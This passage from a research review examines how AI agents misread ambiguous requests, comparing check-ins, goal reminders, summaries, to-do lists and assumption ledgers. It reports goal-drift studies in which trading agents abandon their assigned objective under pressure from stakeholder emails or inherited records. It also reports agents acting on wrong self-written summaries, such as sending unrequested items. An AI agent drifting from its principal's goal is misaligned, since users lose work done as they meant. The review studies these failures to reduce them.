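Their method also schedules fewer checks for more reliable agents. In a simulated 16-step task, it placed a check after nearly every step when the agent got 70% of its steps right, and only one at the end when it got 99% right. That makes sense for slips, but an agent can carry out 99% of its steps correctly and still use the wrong quarters throughout. As agents get better at carrying out their work, a schedule based on reliability would move the only check to the end, when a misreading has wasted the most work.

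### An early question, regular check-ins or a trigger?

None of these experiments compared the three approaches on misread requests, but a rough calculation shows how much the choice could matter. Suppose the revenue report takes 30 actions of 10 seconds each, a check-in takes 30 seconds, and there is a 40% chance that calendar quarters are wrong. If they are wrong, the manager notices at the first check-in and the agent redoes everything up to that point.

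| When the agent checks with the manager | Time spent on check-ins | Expected time spent redoing work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, after action 3 | 30 seconds | 12 seconds | 42 seconds |
| After every 5 actions | 180 seconds | 20 seconds | 200 seconds |
| Once, at the end | 30 seconds | 120 seconds | 150 seconds |

The early question is easily the best option, because the misreading is there from the start and the manager has to catch it only once. For this kind of mistake alone, regular check-ins are even slower than a single check at the end. They might still be worthwhile if they also catch slips along the way, or if the manager is likely to miss the problem the first time. If the manager notices the mistake only half the time, one early check leaves a 20% chance that the report covers the wrong quarters. More check-ins would lower that risk, but perhaps not by much, since a manager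 who overlooks the quarters once may well do so again. Asking directly about the fiscal year would probably help more than having the manager look at the tables again.

The calculation also assumes that the agent already knows what to ask after three actions. If the first sign of trouble is a memo the agent opens at step 12, an early question about something else won't help. A trigger is useful in such cases. It could be an event, such as finding a file that conflicts with the agent's reading, so that it doesn't depend only on how unsure the agent says it is.

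A reasonable policy would be for the agent to look briefly through the files, ask about its main assumption before building on it, and ask again if new evidence conflicts with that assumption or before doing anything irreversible. The SWE-Bench Pro results suggest that even a late answer can be well worth having. The agent could then start again in a fresh context with the corrected request, which would reduce the influence of its earlier work but require redoing it.

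## Does restating the objective keep an agent on the task the user meant?

Restating the objective means putting the goal back into the agent's context while it works, without adding any new information from the user. Developers do this because agents can lose track of their instructions. Whether it would help the revenue agent depends on what has gone wrong.

Suppose the manager had asked for revenue "by fiscal quarter, starting 1 February". The agent begins correctly, but by step 25 it is grouping sales from January to March because the database labels them that way. This is goal drift, a gradual departure from an objective that the agent was correctly given. Repeating the manager's sentence could fix it, because the sentence contains the answer. In the original example, though, the manager wrote only "revenue by quarter", and the agent hasn't drifted, because it has used calendar quarters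 since its first query. Repeating that request at step 25 wouldn't reveal the mistake, since the words still fit the agent's wrong reading.

Research on restating the goal has mostly studied drift. It has measured behaviour or the text models produce, not how sure an agent was of its reading of the task.

### A trading agent under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News articles and emails from stakeholders then argued for the other goal, but never told the agent to change its own. The drift score compares the share of the available budget that went into stocks serving the assigned goal, without pressure (φ_b) and with it (φ_e):

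$$\text{drift} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

If an agent puts 90% of its budget into such stocks without pressure and 40% under pressure, its score is 0.5.

All four models, which date from 2024, drifted. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A stronger system prompt reduced drift in every case. When the goal was profit, for example, the prompt told the agent that profit was its "one and only goal" and to ignore emissions completely.

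That prompt repeated the goal and also specified what to do when the two aims conflicted, which the short version had left open. With the short version, an agent whose clients keep writing about emissions might reasonably conclude that emissions matter a little. Some of the measured drift may therefore have come from interpreting a vague instruction, and the stronger prompt may have worked partly by clarifying it. The experiment can't separate the effects of the added emphasis and the added information.

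Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the test with a more explicit prompt and models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from minor fluctuations, only the older GPT-4o-mini drifted over 30 steps.

The newer models did worse when they took over a run that had already gone wrong. Menon and colleagues gave them a 30-step record of GPT-4o-mini drifting from its goal, then had them continue for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini without reasoning generally drifted further. With reasoning turned on, Claude and Gemini typically identified the right goal but still didn't pursue it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to it consistently. The goal was in the system prompt throughout, so a reminder would have repeated what some of these models had already identified.

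In another version, the agent had to pursue low emissions for a while and then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini ran the first phase and the first ten steps of the second before a newer model took over. When the first phase lasted 32 steps, GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently got back to zero drift. Most of the others put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the environmental stocks they already held. A revenue agent could make the same mistake by using fiscal quarters for new tables and leaving the old calendar-quarter tables in the report.

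Here too, some apparent drift came from an unclear instruction. Arike and colleagues didn't explicitly tell the agent that its budget included the stocks it already held. Adding this to the prompt allowed GPT-5-mini to follow the goal consistently but made little difference to most of the other models.

Menon and colleagues also tested whether a correct goal at the top of the context could outweigh a model's own earlier work. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently failed to switch, while Claude with reasoning did well. This resembles restating a goal, but the new goal sat above the 15 steps of old work in the context. A reminder placed after that work might be harder to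 miss.

These results come from ten runs per condition, with models now about a year old or older. The trading results may not carry over to other tasks, since an inherited record had a quite different effect in a simulated emergency room. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) did find drift in coding agents that had to follow a constraint in their system prompt. It identifies the model's own values, pressure from its surroundings and the amount of accumulated context as likely factors.

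### Does drift level off?

One might expect an agent to keep moving further from its goal as a conversation gets longer. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift settles at a stable level, which reminders can lower. At each turn, they compare the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, which has the same goal and conversation. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

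$$D_t = \sum_y q_t(y)\,\log\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}$$

Here q is the tested model's probability for token y and p is the reference model's. The divergence is zero if the two models agree exactly. If the tested model gives two tokens 0.5 each and the reference gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.51.

This measures distance from GPT-4.1, not from what the user meant. A model that mistakenly assumed calendar quarters could score close to zero if GPT-4.1 would assume them too.

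Dongre and colleagues describe the change from one turn to the next as

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t$$

where g is a systematic push that depends on the current divergence, η is random noise and δ is the effect of a reminder. To estimate the push, they fit a straight line, a + bD, to the observed changes. If b is negative, high values tend to fall and low values tend to rise, and the expected change is zero at D = −a/b. They call this point the equilibrium. For Llama-3.1-70B, a was 15.5 and b was −1.05. The line predicts a fall of about 5.5 from a divergence of 20, and an equilibrium of 14.8.

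The researchers tested reminders in two settings. In one, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asked for conflicting changes, such as a personal anecdote. In the other, the model played a customer with a fixed goal, talking to a shop or airline's service agent. The researchers restated the goal at turns 4 and 7 of the customer conversations. The table gives averages over all turns, without and with reminders. OpenAI's o1 rated each reply from 1 to 5 on how well it fitted the goal, the customer's profile and the conversation.

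| Model | Divergence | Change | Judge's score | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.83 → 5.39 | −7% | 2.84 → 3.30 | 0.573 → 0.556 |
| Qwen2-7B | 6.82 → 6.38 | −6% | 2.86 → 3.38 | 0.538 → 0.532 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 6.88 → 6.07 | −12% | 2.69 → 3.42 | 0.506 → 0.516 |

The measures don't fully agree. Divergence fell for all three models, but similarity, which should rise, also fell slightly for two of them. For Llama-3.1-70B, average divergence fell by 12% while the fitted equilibrium rose from 14.8 to 15.7. The fitted values appear to come from the rewriting task, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but the rise doesn't support the claim by Dongre and colleagues that the equilibria consistently fell. The equilibrium fell for Llama-3.1-8B, from 20.4 to 17.6, and for GPT-4.1, from 1.8 to 0.6. The paper also gives a second set of average divergences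 that are more than ten times smaller, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The evidence for a pull towards equilibrium is also weak. If divergence only varied randomly around a fixed average, a high turn would usually be followed by a lower one, and b would be about −1. Four of the six fitted values are close to that, between −0.96 and −1.25. For Llama-3.1-8B with reminders, b was −2.44, so the swings would grow each turn instead of settling. Each rewriting conversation lasted eight turns, which gives only seven changes to fit a line to.

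The results do support the more modest conclusion that divergence didn't keep growing over these short conversations and that the judge preferred the replies of models that got reminders. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B went over a word limit for two turns, and because the limit was a clear instruction, repeating it was enough to bring the model back within it.

### The user's words or the agent's

A reminder can repeat the user's words or the agent's interpretation of them. Repeating the user's words can help an agent that has forgotten them, but it doesn't resolve any ambiguity. If a manager asks for "revenue by quarter", an agent might give a probability of 0.6 that this means calendar quarters. The reminder would be the same whichever quarters the manager meant, so the probability should stay at 0.6. Rereading the phrase might prompt a good agent to notice that "quarter" has two meanings,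 but it provides no evidence about which one the manager meant.

Repeating the agent's own paraphrase is riskier. If a summary contains "Task: report revenue by calendar quarter", a guess with a 60% chance of being correct now looks like an instruction.

Forgetting is a problem when software compacts an agent's history. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) takes long runs that succeeded, compacts the context partway through, and tests whether a model can still finish the task. Claude Opus 5 did best, at 68.5% accuracy, and the average was 56.7%. Keeping a record of the goal probably helps. In *Pack Light, CarryOn* (2026), an agent worked on 40 computer tasks while the software folded away older steps. When the researchers hid its record of goals, constraints and unresolved requirements, but let it see what it had finished, it completed seven tasks instead of nine, and its partial-credit score fell from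 56% to 44%. The difference in completed tasks is small, and the record held more than the goal.

The best evidence on paraphrases comes from Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*. They collected 29 prompts that agent software uses to request summaries, and found that 21 ask for decisions or next steps as well as a record of events. They then studied 667 summaries from GPT-5.6 Luna as it worked on everyday tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of phone and web apps. Another model checked whether each entry had a source in the tool results or the previous summary:

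| Part of the summary | Entries without a source |
|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 3% |
| Constraints and rules | 11% |
| Decisions | 21% |
| Open to-dos | 68% |
| Pending user requests | 86% |

An entry without a source can still be correct. The user's instruction didn't count as a source, so even a faithful copy of it could go in the right-hand column. Min and Chen found that 91% of the unsourced entries were correct, compared with 92% of the sourced ones.

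But 29 of 35 failed runs failed because the agent carried out a wrong entry in its summary. In 15 of these, the summary had restated the task with a different meaning. For example, one user wanted to send a friend movie titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into a to-do about sending the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. These proportions are rough, because language models traced the causes of the failures and the failures came from only ten groups of similar tasks.

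The user's original instruction stayed in the context, word for word, in all of these runs, so having the correct wording there didn't protect the agent from a wrong paraphrase.

Min and Chen also tested a method that deletes the unsourced entries from each summary and changes nothing else. The table gives the percentage of tasks that an agent solved in all three attempts. OfficeBench is a set of office tasks.

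| Tasks and model | Full history | Ordinary summaries | Pruned summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6 | 64.3 | 73.2 |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8 | 55.4 | 62.5 |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8 | 68.4 | 73.7 |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6 | 74.7 | 76.8 |

Pruning improved reliability in all four settings. Average success rose by one to five points in three of them and fell by one point in the fourth. In one task, the user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log, "except I did not meditate today". The summary recorded a decision to leave meditation out, and the agent deleted the meditation line in two of three runs. Without that entry, the agent went back to the user's words and correctly changed the answer to "no" every time.

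This controlled comparison supports the case against repeating the agent's paraphrase. But pruning removed plans and decisions as well as restated tasks, so removing misreadings may not account for the whole gain. And when the agent's own model decided which entries to delete, reliability fell below that of the ordinary summaries in three of the four settings.

Pruning would help the revenue agent less. In the habit log, the user's words made the intended task clear, so returning to them fixed the mistake. "Revenue by quarter" is ambiguous, so an agent that returned to it would face the same choice as before and would probably choose calendar quarters again. Pruning might even delete a useful note such as "assumed calendar quarters, not confirmed", because no tool result supports it.

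### Reminders, plans and to-do lists

Coding agents often get reminders when something suggests a problem, such as an attempt to finish with items left on a to-do list. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes eight such triggers. It reports that agents complied noticeably more when a reminder appeared as a user message than as a system message, but gives no figures. It also says that reminders "reinforce existing instructions; they do not introduce new ones", which is why they can't settle an ambiguous request.

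A reminder tied to a specific event can reduce mistakes. In *OPRD*, Luo, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran the small model Qwen3.5-4B twice on each of 200 coding tasks. In one of the two runs, the model got a reminder when a tool result warranted it, for example to keep it from editing code without evidence that the code needed changing. The runs with reminders had fewer of all four kinds of error the researchers counted, including ignored tool feedback and unjustified changes in scope. However, the reminders pointed the agent to something it had just seen, rather than simply restating the goal.

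Luo and colleagues then trained the model to behave as if it had the reminders. The trained model made about half as many errors as the original (222 against 446), and its average solve rate across three benchmarks was 11.3 percentage points higher. But the training also included 8,000 successful coding runs, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the reminders.

Repeating the agent's plan has a weaker record. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, had Llama-3.1-70B write a plan near the start of a household task, then tried different ways of shortening its history. Each condition had 150 runs:

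| What the agent could see | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Full history | 56.7% |
| Recent messages only | 22.0% |
| Recent messages and the plan | 20.7% |
| Recent messages and reminders | 24.7% |

The agent got about six reminders per run, and they changed the number of successful runs by only four out of 150. The plan and the reminders couldn't replace the lost observations, such as what the agent had found in each room. Mehta and Datta no longer have the results for individual tasks, so they couldn't test whether any of these differences was more than chance.

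A plan may need to be enforced to have much effect. In *Bridging Thought and Action* (2026), a simulated robot did better on the hardest navigation tasks when the software limited it to tools that fit a stored plan than when it was only shown the plan. Enforcement is useful if the plan is right, but if the revenue agent's plan says "group sales by calendar quarter", enforcing it would make the misreading harder to correct.

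A to-do list restates the task in small pieces. In a controlled test in *CP-Agent* (2025), Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted logic and scheduling puzzles with and without a tool for writing and updating such a list. On 20 easy puzzles with three runs each, the list raised successes from 59 to 60, and the model processed nearly three times as much text. On 20 hard puzzles, successes fell from 52 to 45 with the list.

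The list's effect varied widely between puzzles. It helped with three hard puzzles, including two that the agent had never solved without it. But with the list, the agent failed all three runs of three other puzzles that it had always solved before, including the old riddle of the wolf, the goat and the cabbage. The researchers suspect that keeping the list sometimes distracts the agent, and they turned it off by default. The puzzles were clearly stated and the whole history stayed in the context, so there was little risk of the agent forgetting or misreading the task. To-do lists might be more useful in long runs with compaction, but this test gives no reason to expect them to correct a misreading. If the agent has misread the task, ticking off an item such as "make calendar-quarter tables" could even make the wrong work look like progress.

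### Writing the reading down

An agent could instead record its reading as an assumption that someone can challenge. A good entry for the revenue report might be "Assumed calendar quarters. Alternative: fiscal quarters. Not confirmed. Affects tables 1 to 30." Unlike a goal summary, this keeps the guess separate from the instruction. Researchers have built several similar systems, but haven't yet shown that the finished work matches the user's intent more often as a result.

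*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) applies the idea to code. A language model examines a request and the program written for it, then lists the program's assumptions, meaning the choices that the request didn't specify, with alternatives. For example, a request to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target doesn't specify whether to return the numbers or their positions. When the user changes an assumption, the system rewrites only the parts of the program that depend on it.

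Wu tested this on 180 vague programming tasks with 676 known assumptions. The best combination of open models had an F1 of 0.82 for identifying assumptions of the right type, but only 0.66 when it also had to describe the same decision as the answer key. GPT-4o scored higher, but it had written the first version of that key. An assumption is especially easy to miss when nothing in the code looks unusual. The revenue agent's date grouping could be an example, since a query by calendar quarter looks ordinary.

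Wu also compared ways of revising the program after a change to one assumption:

| Method | Share of the program that changed | Programs with valid syntax |
|---|---|---|
| New prompt | 57% | 100% |
| Regenerate the whole program | 55% | 100% |
| Ask a model to edit the program | 31% | 100% |
| AssumptionMiner | 24% | 83% |

AssumptionMiner made the smallest edits but broke one program in six, usually because the edit also affected another part of the code. Wu didn't test whether the valid programs did what the user wanted. The smaller edits may be easier to review, but the results don't show that they produced better programs.

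*Solver Agent* (Morgensztern, Fierro Cota and Mininno, 2026) uses assumption records for long calculations in theoretical physics. Before deriving anything, the main agent must write its interpretation of the problem, its definitions and its conventions in a permanent ledger. Each later entry lists the earlier ones it depends on. If the agent revises an assumption, the old version stays in the ledger, and anyone can trace which results relied on it. With such a ledger, the revenue agent could find every table built on calendar quarters when a late answer arrives.

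Separate copies of a language model check the work. Some review a single step, seeing only that step and the ledger entries it depends on. Another reviews the whole ledger before the user gets the answer, looking for assumptions the agent didn't record. The researcher can also read and correct the ledger during the run. But a reviewer built on the same model could share the agent's misreading, and as Morgensztern and colleagues point out, nobody can examine an assumption until it is written down.

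They used the system to prove a new theorem and, in their experience, it was more reliable than ordinary chat interfaces. They report no controlled comparison with an agent that had no ledger. Zhang and colleagues' StateForge keeps similar records, but simpler recaps did not do measurably worse.

Showing people a record of their goals can make supervision easier, though it may not improve the result. *OnGoal* (Coscia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested a chat interface that lists the user's goals, marks whether each reply confirms, contradicts or ignores them, and explains each verdict with examples from the text. Twenty people had 15 minutes to write an article with GPT-4o for two imaginary bosses, whose six goals partly conflicted. For instance, one boss wanted conversational language and the other formal. Both groups of ten could see the goals, but only one group saw the verdicts.

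| | Ordinary chat | OnGoal |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Effort of reviewing progress (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Goals confirmed | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Goals ignored | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Users' rating of how well a reply met a goal (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.5 |

OnGoal clearly reduced mental demand and the effort of reviewing. The system's own verdicts showed no evidence that it helped people meet more goals, but people using it thought the replies met their goals better. The display may have caused these higher ratings, because people were more confident in their judgment when it agreed with the system's. They rated the accuracy of the system's verdicts at only 2.9 out of 5.

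The goals in this study were fixed and fairly clear, so the study didn't test whether people would notice a misread goal. A goal tracker that displayed "Revenue by quarter: confirmed" would be correct for both the calendar report and the fiscal report. "Revenue by calendar quarter, assumed" would at least let the manager see the assumption and object to it.
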